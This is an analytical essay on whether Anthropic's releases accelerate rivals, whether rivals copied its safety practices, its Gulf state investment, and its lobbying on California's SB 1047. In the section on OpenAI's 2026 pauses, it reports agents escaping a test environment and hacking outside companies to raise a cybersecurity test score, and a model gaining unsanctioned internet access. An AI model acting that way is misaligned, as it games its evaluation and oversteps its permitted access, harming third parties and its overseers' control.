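In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), readers of the forum LessWrong asked whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers, which is expensive and would make little sense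 in an ordinary training cycle.

The suspicion and the replies to it are both reasonable, but training records could settle the matter. If they show that Anthropic had reserved computing capacity for a pretraining run in November and then used it for safety work or left it idle, the delay was a real sacrifice. If the capacity went into making existing models more capable, the company gave up less than the announcement implied. Embedded evaluators should be able to check this without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

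Investors did not seem to think the delay would hurt the business. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. This is weak evidence of the delay's effect, because other news may have moved the price. For example, Nolan reported unconfirmed rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

### A field without Anthropic

Nobody can measure how much Anthropic has sped up the race, because that would require observing a world in which it was never founded. Its founders had helped build GPT-3, and if they had stayed at OpenAI, that company might have moved faster, been more careful, or both. Without Anthropic, other companies would have bought most of the chips it now uses. Programmers would almost certainly still have coding agents, though perhaps a little later and with less competition among sellers.

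Anthropic's critics and defenders can cite the same events. OpenAI released Codex CLI 51 days after Anthropic previewed Claude Code. A critic can call that a reaction, while a defender can say that the two companies had the same idea.

OpenAI's internal launch calendar would be better evidence than the public dates of whether Claude Code sped up the release of OpenAI's tool. If OpenAI had planned to release the tool in June and moved it to April after seeing Claude Code, Anthropic brought the launch forward by about two months. Claude Code had no effect on the date if OpenAI had always planned to launch in April. The same test would work for GPT-4o, or for any model that followed Mythos.

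Even a changed launch date wouldn't show that a rival had sped up development, because a company can release a finished model sooner without training the next one any sooner. The dates on which rivals approved large training runs and ordered chips would therefore be better evidence about the danger. If those decisions tended to follow Anthropic's releases, and rivals' internal documents showed that competition from Claude was a reason, the critics would have a strong case. If rivals had set their budgets a year in advance, Anthropic's individual releases could have made little difference, although its presence in the market might still have pushed the budgets up. Companies keep such records private, but some may come out in the subscribers' antitrust suit, since the plaintiffs have reason to ask how the defendants set their pace.

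If every developer published its perplexity losses, as OpenAI has started to do, researchers could check whether rivals' underlying models improved faster after Claude Code or Mythos. They would still have to separate Anthropic's influence from the effects of more chips and better training methods.

Anthropic's release pause is a rough test of whether its releases speed up the race. If OpenAI and Google release models quickly mainly because Anthropic does, they should release them less often in early 2027, while Anthropic has no new frontier model on sale. If they keep the same pace, they may be responding to each other and to Chinese developers, or using the time to catch up. A slowdown at OpenAI would be hard to interpret, however, because its own safety problems could have caused it.

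## Whether rivals have copied its safety practices

Even if Anthropic speeds up its rivals, it could make AI safer overall by making them more careful. Amodei now bases much of his case for leading the field on this influence. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI) have all adopted some of the same safety practices as Anthropic. They may have copied Anthropic, or they may have been responding to a law, a government's request or an accident of their own.

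| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy on catastrophic risk | Sept 2023 | Dec 2023 | May 2024 | Feb 2025 | Draft Feb 2025, final Aug 2025 |
| Special safeguards against biological misuse | May 2025 | Apr 2025, extended July 2025 | Aug 2025 | No clear date | By Aug 2025 |
| Published risk reports | Company-wide, Feb 2026 | On single models, Mar 2023 | On single models; separate reports on severe risks from Nov 2025 | On single models | On single models, Aug 2025 |
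| Embedded evaluators | Promised Sept 2026, since begun | Promised Sept 2026 | None known | None known | None known |
| Delaying a model on safety grounds | 2022, Apr 2026, Nov 2026 | 2019, Aug and Sept 2026 | 2021–22 | June 2023 | None known |

Dates can rule out imitation when a rival acted first, but they cannot prove it when Anthropic did.

### Written policies

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework 90 days after Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy. The two had the same basic design, which called for stricter safeguards when tests found dangerous abilities. No law required such a policy in 2023, and OpenAI had not had a serious accident, so it is plausible that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

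But OpenAI had already announced in October that it was writing a policy, and the British government was asking leading developers to publish theirs before its AI summit on 1 November. The evaluators who later became METR had also helped develop the idea and were urging the whole industry to adopt it, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have been influenced by the same people.

Governments clearly influenced when the later policies came out. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before a summit in Seoul in May 2024. At that summit, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish such policies before the next summit in February 2025. Meta published its policy a week before that deadline, and xAI had only a draft by then. Anthropic may still have had an indirect influence, because the policies promised in Seoul were to include danger thresholds and planned responses much like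 those in its own.

Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai made the same promise to governments in Seoul, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that neither had published a framework. It also noted that the five companies with frameworks had expanded them as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Anthropic helped to pass California's law, so it can claim some credit for this too, although complying with a law is different from following Anthropic's example.

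If OpenAI did copy Anthropic in 2023, that is some evidence against Amodei's claim that influence depends heavily on being at the frontier, because Claude was well behind GPT-4 at the time.

### Biological safeguards and risk reports

OpenAI introduced one kind of biological safeguard before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it gave its o3 and o4-mini models an automated monitor that blocked dangerous requests about biology. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections five weeks later. OpenAI applied a fuller set of safeguards to ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind added protections to a Gemini model in August.

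Anthropic had published research on its filters in early 2025, before any of these releases, and rivals could have learned from it. But the simplest explanation for the close dates is that several companies' models became good at biology at about the same time, and each company's own policy then required more protection. A company that copied its policy from Anthropic in 2023 could therefore have added a safeguard in 2025 without copying anything else.

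Rivals have copied Anthropic's safety practices unevenly. Future of Life Institute reviewers called Meta's framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. They also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model they assessed. Such a trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help.

OpenAI was also early with safety reports on individual models, publishing one for GPT-4 in March 2023. More recently, Anthropic introduced a regular company-wide report that also covers models it uses only internally. No rival is known to publish an equivalent. California has required a report with each new frontier model since January 2026, so recent reports on single models are poor evidence that rivals copied Anthropic.

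xAI's case does suggest that peers can influence a company's safety practices. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. About six weeks later, it published a report along with its final risk policy. However, EU obligations for such models had begun that month, and xAI had agreed to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice.

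### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are the clearest case of a rival responding to Anthropic. On the same day that Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea, Altman promised that OpenAI would have them too. No law required either company to do so. Amodei writes that a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry. If Google DeepMind or Meta follows now, government pressure will be a strong alternative explanation to Anthropic's influence.

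OpenAI also had its own reason to agree, since its agents had attacked outside companies two months earlier. Altman promised only the general idea. An evaluator who can read training records, question staff and publish criticism without the company's permission is much more useful than one who works in the office but can read only approved documents. A company could call both "embedded". To judge whether OpenAI has copied the practice, outsiders need to know what its evaluators can see, who pays them and whether the company can veto their reports.

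Anthropic did not lead on every kind of outside scrutiny before September. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, who considered evidence up to early June, wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". They ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wider range of outside testers. They also complained that OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited their testers' independence by paying them. Anthropic may therefore have been catching up with OpenAI on outside testing when it moved ahead on embedding.

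### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

The practice of delaying a model for safety predates Anthropic. OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei and several of his future co-founders worked there. Google kept its LaMDA chatbot from the public in 2021 and 2022, and Meta withheld a speech-generating model in 2023 because people might misuse it. These decisions mostly reflected worries about fraud, falsehood or reputation, and worries about catastrophic risks came later.

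OpenAI's changes in 2026 are harder to explain. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives the sequence of events. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

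OpenAI is slowing down its AI training (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, gives the reasons as the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's coming Astra model might reach its "Critical" level of cyber ability. It also describes more secure research environments, wider monitoring of models' written reasoning and more alignment research. The first two measures directly repair what had gone wrong, and OpenAI would have needed them even if Anthropic had never existed.

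In a second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* ties this pause to another incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause came eight days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, but the timing alone is not enough to show imitation.

Anthropic's influence is easier to see in what OpenAI said. OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown within days of Anthropic's June statement, weeks before it disclosed the attack. By 28 September it had gone beyond general support. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation is modelled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument borrowed from older industries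 such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had written about making such arguments for its models since 2024, but so had government researchers and other developers.

The accident probably determined when OpenAI acted and most of what it did first. Anthropic may have made it easier for OpenAI to act by showing that a leading company could talk about slowing down without losing its customers. An OpenAI employee who attended the August meetings could say whether anyone mentioned Anthropic.

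OpenAI also influenced Anthropic. Its disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and the attack helped change Amodei's mind about speed.

*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports another OpenAI delay, in which the company first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government asked it to, so that officials could assess the model. This closely resembled Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in April, but the government's request is enough to explain OpenAI's decision without imitation.

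### OpenAI's measure of training progress

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published how the company's pretraining loss had fallen since GPT-3.5 and proposed the measure as a basis for shared limits, a step Anthropic had not taken.

To calculate the loss, a developer has a model read a passage one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assign a probability to each possible next token. If the model assigned probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log *p*. The average loss over many tokens is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score about 0.69.

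Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.7, according to the extract in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* by Davidmanheim (2026). He wants developers to agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring models' reasoning. They would then set the next limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not specified the exact threshold or how a company would pass the check.

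Davidmanheim objects that the two companies' figures are not comparable, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 97.5. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses per token are 0.75 and 0.65, so the first is still short of Pachocki's range while the second appears to have passed it. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this. A limit on loss would also leave a company free to make its models more capable through later training.

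Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks OpenAI for the disclosure and quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's comment that it was "More than Anthropic did!" In Pachocki's post, the word "shared" in a reference to safety measures links to Amodei's September essay, which is a small piece of evidence for Amodei's theory.

Anthropic first responded to the disclosure with one sentence in Amodei's November essay, and Zarkesh considered that response dismissive. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a fuller answer on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls Pachocki's article valuable and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, "responding in kind". He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which a complete system would have to make up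 for.

This is a race to the top in which OpenAI led and Anthropic followed about two weeks later. It also bears on Zarkesh's worry that Anthropic would find a reasonable objection to every such proposal. Kaplan did raise objections, but he first disclosed the same closely guarded information, and he asked to work on shared measures. Whether Anthropic would accept a limit that bound it sooner than OpenAI has not been tested.

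### Copying that weakens safeguards

Companies can also copy each other's exceptions to safety policies. In October 2024, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its requirements if a reckless rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework six months later. If the 90-day gap between the two companies' original policies is a sign of imitation, this six-month gap is too.

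The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally. Sabina Nong, who led its evidence collection, said that OpenAI had made its promise conditional on competitors, while Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely" (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic's retreat can't fully explain the weaker promises, because OpenAI added its clause ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

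Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise to pause counts against the idea of a race to the top. In February 2026, it said it could not bind itself alone while competitors moved ahead without strong safeguards. By then it had been setting an example for more than two years. If rivals had copied the promise as well as the policy's format, Anthropic would have had much less reason to drop it.

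In the summer, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including some at Anthropic, signed a petition asking Washington to support an international way to slow AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported.

Zarkesh thinks the problem is partly Anthropic's manner. The letter credits the company with setting important precedents for safety and transparency but argues, as EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports, that an example has little effect on companies that don't trust whoever sets it. Altman's quick promise on evaluators suggests that companies may still copy some practices from a rival they distrust.

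### What independent grades show

If rivals were copying Anthropic's safety practices, independent graders should see them catching up. The Future of Life Institute's index is the fullest recent comparison. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. They gave letter grades against absolute standards, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) allows a comparison over a year.

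| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 | D+ |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 | F |

Anthropic came first in both editions, and three of the four rivals, all except xAI, narrowed the gap. OpenAI's distance from Anthropic fell from 0.54 to 0.38. This roughly fits Amodei's theory, but new laws would produce the same pattern. The gains are also small, and the institute changed some indicators and reviewers between editions. OpenAI's own grade fell from C+ to C after the winter 2025 edition.

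Anthropic's lead is largest where companies control the evidence. It earned a B+ for sharing information but only a D+ for existential safety, the same grade as OpenAI. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and experts can only give credit for precautions they know about. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute campaigns on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let anyone download their models. But the institute is one of Anthropic's harshest critics, so favouritism probably does not explain Anthropic's first place.

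The index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings, so agreement between the two would be weaker confirmation than it seems. The index's evidence ends on 3 June, so its grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's two pauses or Anthropic's training delay.

### What would confirm or refute the theory

Amodei could supply some of the missing evidence by naming the practices that recruits cited when they turned rivals down and giving the dates. It would support the theory that rivals copied these practices to compete for recruits if they adopted each one within a few months, before any law or government request, and their former managers confirmed that hiring was the reason. It would count against the theory if the managers recalled only legal advice, pressure from officials and accidents as reasons.

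The timing of rivals' safety practices would also help show whether competition or law led to them. If competition did, the companies that compete hardest with Anthropic for staff and customers should copy it soonest, whereas companies covered by a law should all act at about the same time. OpenAI moved quickly and xAI slowly, which fits the first pattern, but two companies are too few to establish it.

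Precautions that slow development are the clearest test of Anthropic's influence on its rivals. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve later ones. No law is known to require this, and the practice is too new for rivals to have had it already. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopts a similar wait in 2027 without an accident or official request prompting it, Anthropic's example will be the best explanation. If neither does, and Anthropic then shortens its own wait because of them, its rivals will have weakened its safety practices.

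## Investment from the Gulf states

Anthropic has sometimes followed its rivals. It turned down Saudi money in 2024 but began accepting Gulf state investment in 2025, after OpenAI and xAI had done so. Its leaders regard AI in the hands of authoritarian governments as one of the technology's main dangers, so this decision is a good test of how they weigh their principles against staying at the frontier.

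### From FTX's shares to the listing

The first Gulf investors bought their shares from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had paid $500 million for a stake in Anthropic in 2021 and collapsed the next year. Its administrators sold the stake to repay customers. Anthropic was not running the sale, but its founders could reject buyers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers, and its executives cited national security, according to one source in a CNBC report republished as Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024).

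A subsidiary of Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state funds, was the largest buyer in the main sale of FTX's Anthropic shares, paying about $500 million, according to CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024). Anthropic has never publicly explained why Saudi ownership threatened national security but Emirati ownership did not. DAMAC, a private property group in Dubai, paid another $50 million, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*.

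None of that money went to Anthropic. Gulf states began to fund the company directly in September 2025, when the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) joined a funding round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. MGX, an AI investment firm founded by Mubadala and the Emirati technology company G42, invested in 2026.

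| Date | Transaction | Gulf state investors | What they paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | FTX sells $884 million of shares | Mubadala subsidiary | About $500 million |
| September 2025 | Series F: $13 billion, valuing Anthropic at $183 billion | QIA | Undisclosed |
| February 2026 | Series G: $30 billion at $380 billion | MGX, QIA | MGX reportedly discussed hundreds of millions |
| May 2026 | Series H: $65 billion at $965 billion | MGX, QIA | Undisclosed |
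| November 2026 | Stock market listing | MGX | Undisclosed |

Anthropic (2026) listed MGX among the co-leaders of the February round. The company's May announcement lists MGX but not QIA. Darasha reports that QIA took part, which is consistent with the announcement because Anthropic listed only "significant investors". No Saudi fund appears in Anthropic's announcements, and Zinner names no Gulf fund among the seven buyers in the private sale that accompanied the listing. But anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares on the Nasdaq, so the company can no longer turn away a Saudi buyer as it did in 2024.

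MGX's stake is larger than reports of its recent investments suggest. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) says this would make MGX one of the largest institutional holders, excluding founders and strategic partners. Anthropic was then worth about $1.76 trillion, so MGX must own at least 1.1% of it.

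The February and May rounds can hardly account for such a gain. Anthropic's valuation rose 4.6-fold between February and the listing, so each dollar MGX invested in February gained at most about $3.60. A $20 billion gain would have required an investment of at least $5.5 billion, but Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) put the amount under discussion at hundreds of millions. Varghese writes that MGX already owned shares before that round. They may be the ones from FTX. Forbes estimates that DAMAC's $50 million purchase is now worth about $1.4 billion, and at the same rate Mubadala's would be worth about $14 billion. If Mubadala passed its shares to MGX, that would explain most of the gain.

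### Amodei's memo

Amodei explained his change of course to staff in a memo that *Wired* obtained in July 2025. Anthropic was negotiating a new funding round at the time and had reportedly talked to several Middle Eastern investors.

He estimated that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and said that without access to that money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" (also quoted in Newsio, 2025). He admitted that the investment would enrich "dictators" and called this a real downside, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

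Amodei then distinguished taking money from Gulf states from giving them control over AI. He was most worried about handing authoritarian governments the AI supply chain, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run models, because they could use it to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. Anthropic had therefore opposed large data centres in the Middle East. It wanted the US government to block them for every company, since otherwise each would gain an advantage by getting closer to Gulf governments than its competitors did. The government did not block them, and Amodei believed most of his rivals were now willing to run their largest training jobs in the region. He proposed to offset some of Anthropic's disadvantage by taking investment that was narrow in scope and purely financial.

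He also saw that an investor who might join the next round has some soft power even if nobody mentions it, and he worried that the largest sums might come with requests for other things. He wanted to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, which he guessed was still many billions, and to refuse any that investors made.

Amodei expected people to call this hypocrisy and treated that as a communications problem. He thought someone could consistently argue that nobody should be allowed to do something, then reluctantly do it if the rule fails and everyone else does it. This reasoning is sound for some rules. For example, someone who favours higher taxes isn't a hypocrite for paying only what the law requires. It works less well for Anthropic, which defends its place at the frontier by the example it sets, because here Amodei gave up some of the company's restraint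 when its rivals didn't copy it.

### Whether the money is passive

American rules on foreign investment help define a "passive" stake. A foreign investor's minority stake in a company with sensitive technology is more likely to attract a national security review if it gives the investor a board seat or observer rights, access to non-public technical information, or a role in decisions about the technology beyond voting its shares.

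The Gulf money looks passive by the first and third of these tests. None of Anthropic's known directors comes from a Gulf fund. If all of MGX's shares carried votes, a stake of 1.1% would give it roughly 1% of the general shareholder vote, which the founders control anyway. QIA's stake is undisclosed, but the founders' control would limit its influence too.

What information the funds receive is harder to assess, because their agreements with Anthropic are not public. Large investors in private companies often receive financial reports that outsiders don't see. According to Varghese, MGX's directors discussed strong revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI in October, while the two companies were preparing for possible listings. Revenue figures would not help anyone build a model. Research plans or security details would be more sensitive, but there is no public evidence that MGX receives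 them from either company.

Anthropic has commercial ties to Gulf companies, but nobody has shown that these came with the investment. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) examined internet records and found that G42 and MGX had both set up their systems so that staff could use Claude. Both were therefore probably customers, but the records don't show what they used Claude for or whether they received special terms. MGX is also indirectly tied to Anthropic through its stake in SpaceX, an American company that rents computing capacity to Anthropic and has its own reasons for the deal.

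Anthropic is not known to train its models in the Gulf, so it appears to have kept to the most important part of Amodei's line. Its rule for customers follows similar reasoning. In September 2025, days after announcing QIA's investment, it barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from places it doesn't serve, such as China. It evidently considers control dangerous but a smaller stake tolerable.

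The distinction between money and control is weakened by the fact that investors can use their profits to buy the infrastructure Amodei wants to keep out of the region. A large AI data centre costs very roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips, so $20 billion in profit would pay for about 0.4 gigawatts. However, Abu Dhabi's state funds already manage well over $1 trillion, and another $20 billion adds little to what the emirate can build as long as export controls restrict its supply of American chips. Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that MGX raised money for its fund from outside investors, so some of the profit may also belong to them.

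### Influence without votes

Amodei had worried about the implicit promise of future investment, and what happened next fits that worry quite well. QIA joined three rounds in nine months, and MGX bought shares three times in 2026. Before each purchase, Anthropic had a reason not to offend a government that might soon invest a large sum.

The strength of that reason depends on how easily Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere. It has raised about $225 billion since the memo. If Gulf states supplied $10 billion of that, which is only a guess, their share was less than 5%. Bloomberg reported during the listing that investors had ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, so Anthropic could easily have replaced MGX's order.

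If Gulf money was easy to replace, the funds had little leverage over Anthropic, but Anthropic also didn't need them to stay at the frontier and could have refused. If Anthropic did need the money, the funds had real leverage. Amodei can fairly reply that he wrote in July 2025, when the company was worth a small fraction of its current value and could not have known how eager other investors would become. That is a good reply for the September 2025 round, but a much weaker one for the listing, when Anthropic had far more offers than it could accept.

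Future pressure is more likely to come from Anthropic's need for computing capacity. Buying capacity at short notice has already cost the company its operating profit once. MGX and its partners own Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, and have committed another $5 billion to expand it. A Gulf investor that could supply capacity during a shortage would offer something Anthropic could not easily get from another shareholder. Renting an MGX-owned building in the United States would also blur the distinction Amodei drew, because the investor would own part of Anthropic's supply chain, although that part would be subject to American law.

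### The critics' case

Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI-powered authoritarianism seemed "too terrible to contemplate". In May 2026 Anthropic argued in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI, and that same month the Emirati investment firm MGX joined its Series H round. The Intercept linked the paper to the investment. The United Arab Emirates bans political parties and has no free press, and the American think tank Freedom House scores it 18 out of 100 for freedom.

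The Intercept's case against MGX is stronger than a general complaint about monarchies. MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, runs Abu Dhabi's national security and intelligence and also chairs G42. Journalists and researchers have linked him to the surveillance and hacking of dissidents. A former G42 engineer told *Wired* that AI had analysed all the calls and messages on ToTok, a chat app connected to G42, for anything the government considered suspicious. This resembles the use of AI that Anthropic's paper condemns in China.

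Matthew Tokson, a law professor who studies AI and security, told The Intercept that the investment suggests Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism are "more based on a cynical policy position" than on sincere concern. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* made a similar complaint after the memo leaked, noting that Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for Claude's principles.

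Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept, so the memo remains its fullest defence of the decision. Because Amodei wrote it for colleagues, the memo is also unusually good evidence of his sincerity. He could have told them that the warnings about authoritarian AI were meant only for Washington, but he repeated the warnings, regretted the decision and explained which part of the danger he still meant to avoid. The memo therefore counts against Tokson's reading, but it supports the criticism that Anthropic gives up a principle when keeping it would threaten its place at the frontier.

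In his January 2026 essay on AI's risks, Amodei wrote that undemocratic governments could in principle seize large data centres on their territory, but that he worried about this less than about China, which develops powerful AI itself. This ranking is reasonable, since no Gulf state leads in building models. The objection about surveillance still applies, because a government can use a model against dissidents without having built it.

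### OpenAI and xAI

Anthropic's ties to the Gulf are narrower than its rivals'. MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024 and later co-led the company's $122 billion round, according to Varghese. OpenAI has also discussed raising money from Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, as Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Money From Saudi Arabia, Indian Investors*. By the end of 2024, xAI's investors included MGX, QIA, Oman's state fund and a Saudi prince's holding company, and MGX later joined its $20 billion round.

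OpenAI and xAI also agreed to the kind of project Amodei had wanted to prevent. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with G42 as a partner. That November xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a state-backed company. A government with such a data centre on its territory could delay permits, cut power or, in the worst case, take the machines, none of which a holder of 1% of Anthropic's stock can do.

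Anthropic kept some of its restraint, at some cost, while its rivals went further. MGX is still unusual in owning part of all three companies. If they agreed to slow down together, MGX would have no reason to prefer one over another, but it would have a stake in how quickly the whole field earned back its money.

### What would show influence

An Anthropic data centre in Abu Dhabi would cross the limit Amodei set, but it would not prove that investors caused the change, since a company desperate for computing capacity might build there anyway. Correspondence in which a fund made its investment depend on the project would be much better evidence, as would a case in which Anthropic turned down equally good capacity elsewhere. If a fund asked for something, Anthropic refused, and the fund stayed out of the next share sale, Amodei would have kept his promise to hold firm.

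Gulf investment could also influence what Anthropic says publicly. Anthropic's May 2026 paper discusses China at length and does not mention the company's Emirati shareholder, MGX. This may be because China is the only authoritarian state close to the frontier. If someone removed a passage on Emirati surveillance from an earlier draft because of MGX, that would show that the investment had influenced the paper.

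The most telling test of the investment's influence would be a Gulf government's misuse of Claude. Anthropic investigates misuse of its models and has publicly accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude for hacking. If it found an Emirati agency using Claude to track dissidents abroad, it could close the accounts and name the agency, as it would for a government that owned no shares. In that case, the investment would have bought no protection. Anthropic could also close the accounts quietly or let the agency carry on, and outsiders would probably learn of either only from an employee.

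## What Anthropic has lobbied for and against

In his memo on Gulf money, Amodei argued that a company can ask for a rule that would bind everyone without adopting it unilaterally. That defence is more convincing if Anthropic does ask for such rules and wants them to be strict. Readers can check this against its lobbying since 2024, because letters and draft laws record several of its requests.

### SB 1047

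SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, developers would have had to set up safety procedures before training a model and assess its risks, subject to outside audits, before using or releasing it. The bill would also have created a state office to oversee these requirements, protected whistleblowers and made owners of large computing clusters check who their customers were.

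On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if legislators made all the changes it wanted. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over poor precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own scaling policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a product for the first time had uncovered many ambiguities. It proposed a system based on deterrence:

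1. Each developer would publish a safety plan and decide for itself what to put in it.
2. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer had no plan, failed to carry it out, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
3. After a catastrophe, the quality of the plan would help decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care and had to share liability.

Suppose a developer spent only one afternoon testing whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. The state could have sued over the inadequate test under the original bill. Under Anthropic's version, the developer would have faced little legal risk until a disaster was imminent or had happened, as long as it had promised only an afternoon of testing and was honest about it.

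The threat of liability is weakest as a deterrent for the disasters that Anthropic worries about most, because the damage could far exceed what a company can pay. A company worth $20 billion that caused $500 billion of damage could pay for at most 4% of it.

Anthropic also asked legislators to abolish the new state office, drop the customer checks, remove criminal penalties, narrow the whistleblower protections and allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident. One request would have helped smaller companies by raising the amount they could spend on adapting somebody else's model before the law treated the result as a new model.

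Wiener amended the bill on 15 August, removing the state office and allowing the attorney general to sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* attributes the limit on lawsuits to Anthropic and says it significantly reduced the bill's power to protect people. But the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, from the campaign for the bill, describes the bar for court orders as "high but reachable when truly necessary".

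Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It still worried about binding requirements for auditors and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. Other companies were much more hostile. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead, and OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

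Anthropic weakened SB 1047 and then gave it more support than most of its rivals did. Its defenders say the stronger bill could not pass, so Anthropic traded it for a weaker one that could. An amendment that halves a law's benefit is still worthwhile if it more than doubles the law's chance of passing. But Newsom vetoed the weakened bill, so nobody knows whether the amendments helped its chances.

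Anthropic also said in the August letter that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once companies had learned what worked. It began asking for such rules less than two years later, which counts in its favour.

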